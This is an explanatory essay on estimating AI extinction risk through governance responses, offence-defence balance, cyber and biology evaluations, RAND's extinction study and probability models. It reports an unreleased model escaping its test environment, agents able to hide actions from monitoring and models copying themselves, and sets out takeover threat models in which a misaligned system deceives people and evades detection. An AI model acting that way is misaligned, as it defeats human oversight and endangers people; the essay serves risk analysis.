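| Ozone loss | In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible, and industry later phased out nearly all of them | A small number of companies supplied the technology | Manufacturers could develop substitutes, and the chemicals gave no country military power |
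| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them, but nobody has used one in war since 1945 | States compete for an advantage, and production needs scarce materials that inspectors can track | A bomb cannot copy itself, and it earns no money for its owner |
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it, and there is no confirmed birth of a cloned person | Countries held back without a worldwide binding treaty | Cloning people offers little profit or power |

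Ozone and cloning are the most encouraging cases, but restraint in both meant giving up little. AI is more like fossil fuels in its profits and nuclear weapons in the power it offers. Even so, nuclear weapons have spread to fewer countries than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s.

The nuclear record shows that partial compliance can be enough to avoid catastrophe, because deterrence can work between several nuclear states. It may not be enough for AI if a single misaligned system can take over. One person can also break a norm against risky science. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies despite a broad consensus against such experiments.

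Governments can also take more than a decade to agree on a response. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, 13 years before the Montreal Protocol, and countries opened the nuclear non-proliferation treaty for signature 23 years after the first bomb. A forecaster who expects dangerous AI by 2030 can't assume that people will have as long. She also shouldn't treat two clear successes in four cases as a 50% success rate, because the four cases are famous examples, not a random sample.

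### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have stopped training at a set level of ability unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company now argues, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that pausing alone could make the world less safe because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

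This should lower the probability that one company stops by itself more than it lowers the probability of an adequate response, because one company pausing alone would rarely have been enough and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge under pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds that the company did not weaken its existing safeguards and promised to match competitors' measures if they were more effective and cost about the same.

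By contrast, OpenAI's pauses should raise the estimates for noticing and acting in time, because they show that a leading company will stop training after a failure even when no law requires it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its restricted test environment. OpenAI paused again in September and resumed on 1 October.

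However, OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. A company also cannot pause in response to failures it does not detect.

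Anthropic's decision in November is stronger evidence, because it did not follow an accident. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of training for its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Amodei called the delays costly. Yet Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which is slight evidence that investors do not always punish caution.

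A company's lead limits how long it can delay without falling behind. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up about half of its lead. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could wait roughly six months before Chinese developers caught up. A longer delay would probably need China's agreement. These limits apply only to companies that insist on staying ahead, but Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge suggests that it is one of them.

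### What governments did

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. On 3 December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outside auditors might find dangers that a company missed, so the accord should slightly raise the estimate for noticing dangers. It adds little to the estimate for being obeyed, because a company can ignore it without penalty.

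The November elections improved the prospects for a binding law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. A law that President Trump opposed would therefore need support from at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Some Republicans favour restrictions, so the result should raise the estimated probability of agreement, though not to near certainty.

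The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed, would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about a fiftieth of the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The bill might count as an adequate response within the United States, but it would not bind developers elsewhere.

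State and European laws already bind AI companies. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which makes it more likely that someone will notice a danger. Lau and colleagues describe a revised federal bill that would override only weaker state laws, so stricter ones could stay in force.

In August, the European Commission gained powers to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers should raise the estimated probabilities that governments will act in time and that developers will obey them. The effect is limited because the law mainly covers models placed on the European market, and a dangerous system might first run inside its developer's own data centre.

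The US-China dialogue is a small positive sign. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that it is meant to help the two governments share testing practices and alert each other to serious incidents. At their November meeting, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the US Treasury secretary. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this, and that Trump opposes any global regulation of the technology. The dialogue could help both governments notice a danger, but so far it has produced no limit on training that either government could check.

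Governments could enforce such a limit by controlling chip sales, because only a few companies can supply the most advanced chips. But they have to be willing to do it. By May the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. The department did not move until November to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. A forecaster should therefore give chip controls some weight, but less than the small number of suppliers alone would suggest.

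On balance, the events of 2026 make an adequate response somewhat more likely. Suppose a forecaster began the year thinking an adequate response had a 40% chance if takeoff is slow, and she thinks the year's events, taken together, were 1.5 times as likely if such a response is coming as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 0.67 to 1, so her probability rises to 50%. She should judge the events together because the July break-in helped cause several of the later pauses and proposals.

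### Why the estimate depends on takeoff speed

The probabilities in the next table are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. As before, "fast" means a takeoff of less than a year.

| Takeoff | Noticing | Agreeing | Acting in time | Being obeyed | Adequate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 20% |
| Slow | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | about 50% |

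Most of the gap comes from the lower chance of acting in time, since laws and inspections take months however fast AI improves. Agreement is also less likely in a fast takeoff, because people have seen fewer failures and whoever is ahead has more to gain by continuing. Obedience is slightly more likely, since fewer developers have had time to catch up.

An adequate response fails to come in 80% of fast takeoffs and 50% of slow ones. Combining this with the opening figures of 31% and 27%, and with the earlier illustrative 32% chance of a fast takeoff, gives the probability that a misaligned, power-seeking system goes unstopped:

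*Fast: 0.32 × 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.079*

*Slow: 0.68 × 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.092*

*Total = 0.171, or about 17%*

A forecaster who used the average response probability of 40% in both cases would get almost the same total. But if she became certain that takeoff would be fast, her estimate would rise too little. It would reach only 19% (0.31 × 0.6), while an estimate that used the response probability for fast takeoff would reach 25% (0.31 × 0.8).

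### Counting each response once

Developers and governments affect several parts of the estimate, so the same action is easy to count twice. The alignment section's final figures of 16% for a slow takeoff and 24% for a fast one already exclude systems whose faults developers notice, and noticing faults is also the first step of the response. Starting from those figures would give 0.68 × 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 0.24 × 0.8 = 11.6%, about a third lower than the 17% above, partly because it counts this step twice.

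A forecaster can also count the effect of a law twice. The alignment estimate includes a 0.3 probability that somebody builds a misaligned system when known methods would work with extra effort. She might lower that number because she expects a law to require the effort. If so, she should not use the same law to raise her estimate of an adequate response. Similarly, if a government pays for vaccine factories that could help stop the spread of an engineered virus, she should count the benefit only in the defence estimate.

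A law can affect two factors without being counted twice if it does two things, such as delaying dangerous training and paying for better defences. The forecaster can keep the effects separate by listing each expected action beside the number it changes. She should also check what any borrowed estimate already includes. Christiano's 15% estimate for takeover by systems that humans build assumes realistic efforts to prevent it, so multiplying it by the probability that the response fails would count those efforts twice.

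## Offence, defence and the step from takeover to extinction

The illustrative estimate so far gives a 17% probability that a misaligned, power-seeking system gets into a position to take over. It might still lose to people who fight back with AI tools of their own, depending on the offence-defence balance.

The offence-defence balance also affects the extinction risk from people who use AI as a weapon. A terrorist group can do this with an AI that follows instructions perfectly, so better alignment wouldn't necessarily reduce this risk. Misuse and AI takeover therefore need separate estimates.

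| | Misaligned system against humanity | People using AI for global destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | One system or many copies of it, perhaps abler than any human | Many possible groups, most of them weak |
| Defenders' own AI tools | May have the same faults as the attacker, or side with it | Probably work as intended |
| Main limit on the attacker | It needs computers, electricity and, at first, human workers | Few people want to kill everyone, and fewer have the means |

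### How the balance changes as both sides invest

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that whether a technology favours attack or defence can change as both sides invest more in it, even if neither gets ahead. In its models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their cyber model concerns faults in software that its makers don't know about. An attacker can use such a fault to break in, unless the defender has also found it and repaired it. Suppose a program has *N* faults, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The expected number that only the attacker knows is:

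*A × (N − D) / N*

With 100 faults and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Faults each side finds | Faults only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 |

When each side has found only a few of the 100 faults, they are mostly different ones, so more searching gives the attacker more ways in. Once each has found more than 50, more searching leaves the attacker fewer ways in, because the defender has found most of the faults. But the attacker may need only one. Even when each side finds 99 faults, there is a 99% chance that the attacker knows the one the defender missed.

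The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new faults. If both sides search with similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same faults, which helps the defender. If developers use AI to write code faster than anyone can check it, new faults will help the attacker. The model also treats finding a fault as the same as repairing it, though users can take weeks to install a repair.

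Defence wins eventually only if it can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it can do this against missiles. If each defensive missile has a 90% chance of stopping its target and both sides fire ten, one attacking missile gets through on average. If both fire 100, ten get through. They leave pathogens to later research, but the same test applies. A vaccine would have to reach almost everyone, however quickly AI designed it. As both sides invest more, defenders therefore seem more likely to gain the advantage eventually in software than in biology.

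Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is more sceptical that new technology upsets the balance, because death rates from war show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of new weapons. A reply, *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For example, countries may respond to deadlier weapons by spending more on defence or avoiding war, which would keep deaths level even if attacking became easier. The historical record gives reason to doubt confident predictions that offence will win, but it contains no case in which one successful attack could have killed everyone.

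### Many attempts against shared defences

A defence that nearly always works can still fail if enough people attack it. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for cumulative yearly risk. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100.

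But the attacks are rarely independent, because they meet the same defences. Suppose a shared defence has a 90% chance of being sound, in which case every attack fails. Otherwise, each attack has a 10% chance of success. A single attack still succeeds 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), but the other probabilities change a lot.

| Outcome of 100 attempts | Independent | Shared defence |
|---|---|---|
| At least one succeeds | 63% | 10% |
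| At least five succeed | 0.3% | 9.8% |

A shared defence makes a first successful attack less likely, but it makes a cluster of successes far more likely. A forecaster therefore has to decide how many successful attacks it would take to cause a global disaster. One release of a contagious virus might be enough, whereas cutting off electricity on several continents would take many separate attacks.

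The number of attempts depends on who can get capable models. Developers can refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the gap stays this small, a developer's restrictions give defenders about half a year to prepare.

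### Evidence from cybersecurity

AISI tests models by asking them to break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had completed a 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours, and no model had completed it before. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

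Those networks were small and had no active defenders, so AISI built a harder one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The successful models designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

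Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), and a larger budget or human help might have produced stronger attacks.

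Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several of them to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for security flaws. The staff found and fixed several real ones, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software.

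*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who argues that to protect a system, its owner must spend more on finding faults than attackers will spend on exploiting them. At $168 each, 1,000 attempts would cost an attacker $168,000. Defenders have an advantage because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs the repair, though small organisations that rarely update their software benefit least.

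### Evidence from biology

In December 2025 AISI reported that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, and that models were better than PhD-level experts at working out why experiments failed.

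Writing a feasible plan is easier than carrying it out, and showing that AI made the difference in the laboratory requires a control group. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models on tasks modelled on the steps of recreating a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

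The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence against a modest benefit, because the plausible range of effects includes more than doubling novices' chance of success. The models were also well over a year old by December 2026, and the trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who are closer to being able to do serious harm.

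In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage without a teacher. It can't show how often this happens, since amateurs who fail attract little attention. Growing a virus also takes different skills from making an explosive.

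Neither the cyber tests nor the novice trial included people responding to an attack. In a real pandemic, people would isolate themselves and develop treatments, and operators could disconnect machines and restore backups during a cyberattack on essential services. The studies also did not test an AI pursuing power for itself.

### The probability that a takeover succeeds

To take over, a misaligned system would have to keep running while people tried to shut it down. It might do this by copying itself across the internet. Transformer reports that models' success rates in AISI's tests of this ability rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Before the models of 2026, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled environment, partly because they had trouble obtaining and keeping access to new computers.

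Zero Energy is a reason to raise the probability that such a system could break into the computers it needs. It is a much weaker reason to think the system could hold them against organised opposition. For illustration, suppose a system in a position to take over succeeds 70% of the time after a fast takeoff and 40% after a slow one, when defenders have had time to strengthen their networks and have AI tools of similar ability. Applying this to the earlier figures of 0.079 and 0.092 gives the probability of takeover:

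*Fast: 0.079 × 0.7 = 0.055*

*Slow: 0.092 × 0.4 = 0.037*

*Total = 0.092, or about 9%*

The 70% and 40% should cover only the struggle after takeover becomes possible, because the estimate of the governance response already includes the chance that people retrain the system or shut it down before then.

### RAND's study of extinction

A takeover need not kill anyone, so extinction requires another step. In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could kill every human being. One of them, Michael Vermeer, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could succeed,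 not whether it would try.

| Means | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even if all 12,000 or so warheads exploded, some people would probably survive | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would escape infection unless the attacker found and killed them too | RAND could not rule it out |
| Heating the planet | It would take industrial production of gases far more potent than carbon dioxide | A true extinction threat, but it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about |

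The study found that an AI would need to meet four conditions:

- It has the objective of causing extinction.
- It controls the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection.
- It can keep operating without humans to maintain it.

The last condition is a serious obstacle today. If a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI would probably stop working before it could reach the survivors.

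RAND also considered combinations of these threats. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND said a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes then hit the places where others survived. A small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The researchers still concluded that extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless someone deliberately tried to cause it.

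### What a takeover would change

RAND's four conditions describe the difficulties facing an AI that people can still oppose. An AI that had already taken over would control many of the physical systems it needed and would have little reason to hide. A forecaster who multiplies the probability of takeover by the probability of meeting all four conditions therefore counts some of the same obstacles twice. After a takeover, the main uncertainties are whether the AI does something that would kill everyone and whether it can manage without human workers.

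Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI in control would have many other means of causing extinction. It could order one part of the population to kill another, and past genocides show that this does not require advanced technology. It would also have no need to hurry, because people could not regain control. This raises the probability of eventual extinction more than the probability of extinction by 2050, since an AI that took its time might not have finished by then.

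A far more capable system might also find a method that nobody at RAND considered. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that such a method exists, and a 20% chance that the researchers would have found it if it did. Their failure to find it lowers her probability only to 44% (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5)). However intelligent the AI was, though, it would still need factories, energy and time, and the argument that it would "find a way" does not show how long that would take.

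An AI could also kill people without intending to. Humans have driven many species to extinction by clearing the land they lived on, often without wanting them dead. An AI that covered the planet with power stations and factories, or altered the atmosphere to suit its machines, might do the same to us. RAND thought nobody could overheat the Earth by accident, partly because it would require hiding the work from human observers, but an AI would not need to hide it after a takeover.

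An AI might also keep people alive because it needed them to repair machines and run mines until robots could replace them. Once it controlled the planet's resources, it would need very little of them to support a few million people, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough for it to spare them. But it might also kill them for a slight reason, such as expecting survivors to build a rival AI. Nobody knows which motives such a system would have. Christiano expected most humans to die in half of his takeover scenarios, so his probability of extinction given takeover could be at most 50%.

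The table gives three illustrative sets of answers, all of which assume a takeover and a deadline at the end of 2050.

| Question, assuming the earlier answers are yes | Sceptical | Middle | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the AI do something that would kill everyone if it continued? | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Can it manage without human workers soon enough? | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Do the last survivors die before the deadline? | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
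| Extinction given takeover | 2.4% | 15% | 73% |
| Multiplied by a 9.2% chance of takeover | 0.2% | 1.4% | 6.7% |

These three forecasters agree about everything up to the takeover, yet their estimates of extinction differ by a factor of 30.

### From severe harm to extinction

Killing 99% of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave 82 million alive. Killing 99.99% would leave 820,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill, because the disaster would have been least able to reach them. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every kind of environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce.

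Evidence that AI can do severe harm therefore raises the probability of extinction much less than it raises the probability of severe harm. Suppose a forecaster gives severe harm a 20% probability and thinks 2% of such disasters would kill everyone, so her probability of extinction is 0.4%. After seeing a new cyber result, she raises her probability of severe harm to 40%. If the additional disasters were as deadly as the ones she already expected, her probability of extinction would double to 0.8%. But if they are mostly attacks on companies and power grids, perhaps only 0.1% of them would kill everyone, and her probability of extinction would rise to 0.004 + 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.42%.

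The same caution applies to people using AI as a weapon. In the shared-defence example, there was a 10% chance that at least one of 100 attacks would succeed. If 2% of those cases ended in extinction, the probability of extinction through misuse would be 0.2%. Evidence that isolated communities would fail to protect themselves, or that one attacker could combine several methods of attack, would raise the 2%. Another successful break-in at a simulated company would mostly raise the 10%.

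## Combining dependent and uncertain parts

The last section put the probability of takeover at about 9%, assuming that somebody can build a dangerous system. A full estimate also needs the chance that nobody can, the chance that a takeover ends in extinction, and the chance of extinction without a takeover. The forecaster can't calculate this estimate by multiplying averages, because a fast takeoff makes several of the later steps more likely to go badly at once. She is also unsure of every number she enters, and people disagree about whether this uncertainty should lower the result.

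### An illustrative model

The model below uses round numbers that are easy to check, and its results are not an estimate of the real risk. The deadline is the end of 2050.

- Dangerous systems arrive with a probability of 80%.
- If they arrive, takeoff has a 40% chance of being fast and a 60% chance of being slow.
- Developers and governments respond adequately in 20% of fast takeoffs and 50% of slow ones. Otherwise their response is weak.
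- If AI takes over, everyone dies before the deadline in 50% of cases.

In this model, an "adequate" response means a serious and timely effort that makes misaligned power-seeking rarer and less likely to succeed but can still fail. The section on responses used a stricter definition, in which an adequate response stopped every dangerous system.

| Takeoff and response | Probability of this case | Misaligned system seeks power | It succeeds | Takeover | Extinction |
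|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, weak | 25.6% | 50% | 60% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| Fast, adequate | 6.4% | 30% | 40% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Slow, weak | 24% | 30% | 30% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Slow, adequate | 24% | 10% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| No dangerous system | 20% | | | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 10.8% | 5.4% |

Because of rounding, the takeover column appears to add up to 10.9%. The first row works like this:

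*Fast takeoff and weak response: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256*

*Takeover in that case: 0.256 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.077*

*Extinction in that case: 0.077 × 0.5 = 0.038*

About a quarter of futures combine a fast takeoff with a weak response, but they account for 71% of the extinctions. A forecaster with limited time should therefore check the numbers for that case first.

This model's 5.4% is much higher than the 1.4% the middle forecaster reached in the last section, mainly because its final step uses 50%, while she thought a takeover would lead to extinction by 2050 in 15% of cases. With her figure, the model would give 1.6%.

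### What goes wrong when we multiply averages

Someone with the same beliefs who writes down only one number for each step would average over the four cases with dangerous systems. That gives a 30.4% chance that a misaligned system seeks power and 34.4% for the success column.

*0.8 × 0.304 × 0.344 × 0.5 = 0.042*

This calculation gives 4.2% instead of the correct 5.4%, although every number in it is a correct average. As in the missed flight example, the mistake is to use an overall probability where the chain rule requires a conditional one. The 34.4% also covers futures in which no system seeks power. Power-seeking is most likely to succeed in fast takeoffs with a weak response, which make up 32% of the futures with dangerous systems but 53% of those in which a system seeks power. The correct conditional probability is therefore higher, at 44.6%, which gives 0.8 × 0.304 × 0.446 × 0.5 =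 5.4%.

Multiplying the averages gives too low an answer here because the same conditions make both steps more likely. If fast takeoffs instead made power-seeking more likely but success less likely, the product would be too high.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may also be correlated if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure. For example, if two companies run their safety monitoring on the same model, a system that fools one monitor will probably fool the other. Multiplying the two overall failure rates would then underestimate the probability that both fail.

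Splitting the futures into four cases removes only the dependence that comes from takeoff and response. A system that seeks power on a large scale has probably already deceived its developers, so it is likely to be more capable than the average system in the same row. A forecaster who pictures an average system when she fills in the success column will repeat the mistake within that row.

Workshop participants discussing a similar model ran into this difficulty with Carlsmith's premise that alignment is hard. The premise can be true in a world where careful developers have aligned systems that help with defence, in one where warning shots have already provoked a strong response, and in one where every system is misaligned. Anyone who assigns a single probability to each later premise has to average over these worlds, weighting each by its probability, and few people can do that in their heads.

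### Adding a route without a takeover

Suppose people using AI as a weapon have a 0.5% chance of causing extinction by 2050. If this is independent of takeover, the probability that at least one route leads to extinction is:

*1 − (1 − 0.0542) × (1 − 0.005) = 0.059*

Adding misuse raises the total from 5.4% to 5.9%. Dependence matters much less here than it did inside the chain. If the two routes never threatened the same future, the total would still be 5.9%. If misuse threatened only futures in which a takeover would have killed everyone anyway, the total would stay at 5.4%. Positive dependence makes it more likely that several necessary steps all happen, but it lowers the total when any one of several routes is enough, because the routes overlap more.

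The 0.5% is still hard to estimate. A weak response by governments might make both misuse and takeover more likely, so a forecaster who expects weak responses should use a higher figure.

### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves. If takeoff is certain to be fast, the model gives a 10.6% chance of extinction, and if it is certain to be slow, the model gives 2.0%. Leaving misuse out, the result for any probability of fast takeoff is therefore:

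*P(extinction) = 0.02 + 0.0856 × P(fast)*

| Input | Values tried | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 10% to 80% | 2.9% to 8.8% |
| Arrival of dangerous systems | 50% to 95% | 3.4% to 6.4% |
| Adequate response | Always to never | 2.2% to 7.0% |
| Extinction given takeover | 2.4% to 73% | 0.3% to 7.9% |

The range for the probability of extinction given takeover comes from the sceptical and alarmed forecasters in the previous section. Varying that probability across its range changes the result by a factor of 30, while varying takeoff speed changes it by a factor of three. This order depends on the ranges, so someone who was almost sure about what follows a takeover would find takeoff speed more important.

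Takeoff speed has a large effect in the model because it changes the quality of the response, the chance that a system seeks power and the chance that it succeeds.

Changing one input at a time also understates the range of reasonable answers. The model gives a 0.1% chance of extinction if the chance of fast takeoff is 10% and the chance of extinction given takeover is 2.4%, but 12.9% if those inputs are 80% and 73%. These combinations are plausible because someone who expects AI to improve explosively may also expect it to manage without human workers soon after a takeover.

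### Drawing the dependencies

An influence diagram shows which variables in a model affect which others. Each variable is a shape, and an arrow from one to another means the second depends on the first. The arrows determine how many probabilities the forecaster has to supply.

| Variable | Depends on | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Nothing else in the model | 1 |
| Takeoff speed | Arrival | 1 |
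| Response | Takeoff speed | 2 |
| Misaligned power-seeking | Takeoff speed, response | 4 |
| Success | Power-seeking, takeoff speed, response | 4 |
| Extinction | Success | 1 |

The model needs 13 probabilities. If the forecaster also wants to distinguish early from late arrival, and thinks the date affects everything from takeoff speed to success, she has to supply 25. Each new yes-or-no influence doubles the number of cases for every variable it affects, so nobody can include every dependence. It makes sense to draw an arrow only where doing so would change the answer enough to matter.

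Leaving an arrow out of a model is also an assumption. The illustrative model has no arrow from takeoff speed to extinction, so a takeover is equally likely to kill everyone whether the takeoff was fast or slow. If 60% of takeovers killed everyone after a fast takeoff and 30% did after a slow one, the total probability of extinction would rise slightly, to 5.8%.

A Bayesian network uses the same kind of drawing and attaches a conditional probability distribution to each variable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one for each attack scenario, partly because the arrows make the assumptions easy to see. The arrows cannot form a loop. This is awkward for AI risk because dangerous incidents provoke regulation, which changes the risk of further incidents. A modeller can deal with this by giving each period its own variables, so that incidents in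 2027 affect laws in 2028, which affect incidents in 2029.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes two related methods that engineers have used for much longer. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches forward to the possible outcomes, such as damage to a reactor core or a safe shutdown. The table of four cases above is a small event tree. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes, joining them with AND where all are needed and OR where one is enough. It lets engineers find the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the disaster. In the illustrative model, misuse alone is one such combination, and a successful takeover followed by everyone's death is another.

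The probabilities are harder to fill in for AI than for reactors, where engineers can use failure records for pumps and valves. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, scenarios for AI catastrophes have become increasingly sophisticated, but there are few systematic ways to give them probabilities or compare their importance. People also disagree about which branches belong in the tree.

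### The Analytica model and Monte Carlo simulation

The most accessible attempt to put Carlsmith's argument into such a form came from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023) presented an interactive model built with Analytica, a program for drawing and running influence diagrams. Anyone could open it in a web browser, set the probabilities of the six premises with sliders, and compare the result with those of Carlsmith's reviewers. One part of the diagram multiplied these probabilities, another held broader arguments about how reliable such predictions are, and a third combined the two using weights the user chose.

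Martin and colleagues hoped this would help people on opposite sides find out where they disagreed. They had seen the approach work in California, where groups had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After a model focused the discussion on specific assumptions, 20 of 22 organisations backed the same plan. This suggests that explicit models can help people work through disagreements, but it is little evidence that a model of AI catastrophe would be accurate, because nobody can inspect a takeover the way biologists can inspect a reef.

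The Analytica model also represents uncertainty about the inputs. Carlsmith's reviewers gave very different answers to the same premises, so the model treats their answers to each premise as a sample and fits a smooth curve to them. It then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which is a way to calculate with uncertain numbers by drawing them at random many times:

1. Draw a probability for each of the six premises from its curve.
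2. Multiply the six.
3. Record the result and repeat thousands of times.

When the curves reflected the full spread of the reviewers' opinions, half of the simulated totals were below 1% and a tenth were above 15%. By contrast, multiplying the reviewers' medians for the six premises gives 9%.

Simulation can also draw events instead of probabilities. To simulate one future from the illustrative model, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and dangerous systems arrive if it is below 0.8. It then draws another number for takeoff speed, and so on until humanity is either extinct or safe. In 10,000 simulated futures, we would expect about 542 extinctions, though the count would usually fall anywhere between 500 and 590 because of chance. More runs would usually bring the share of extinctions closer to 5.4%, but would not help us check whether the 0.8 was right.

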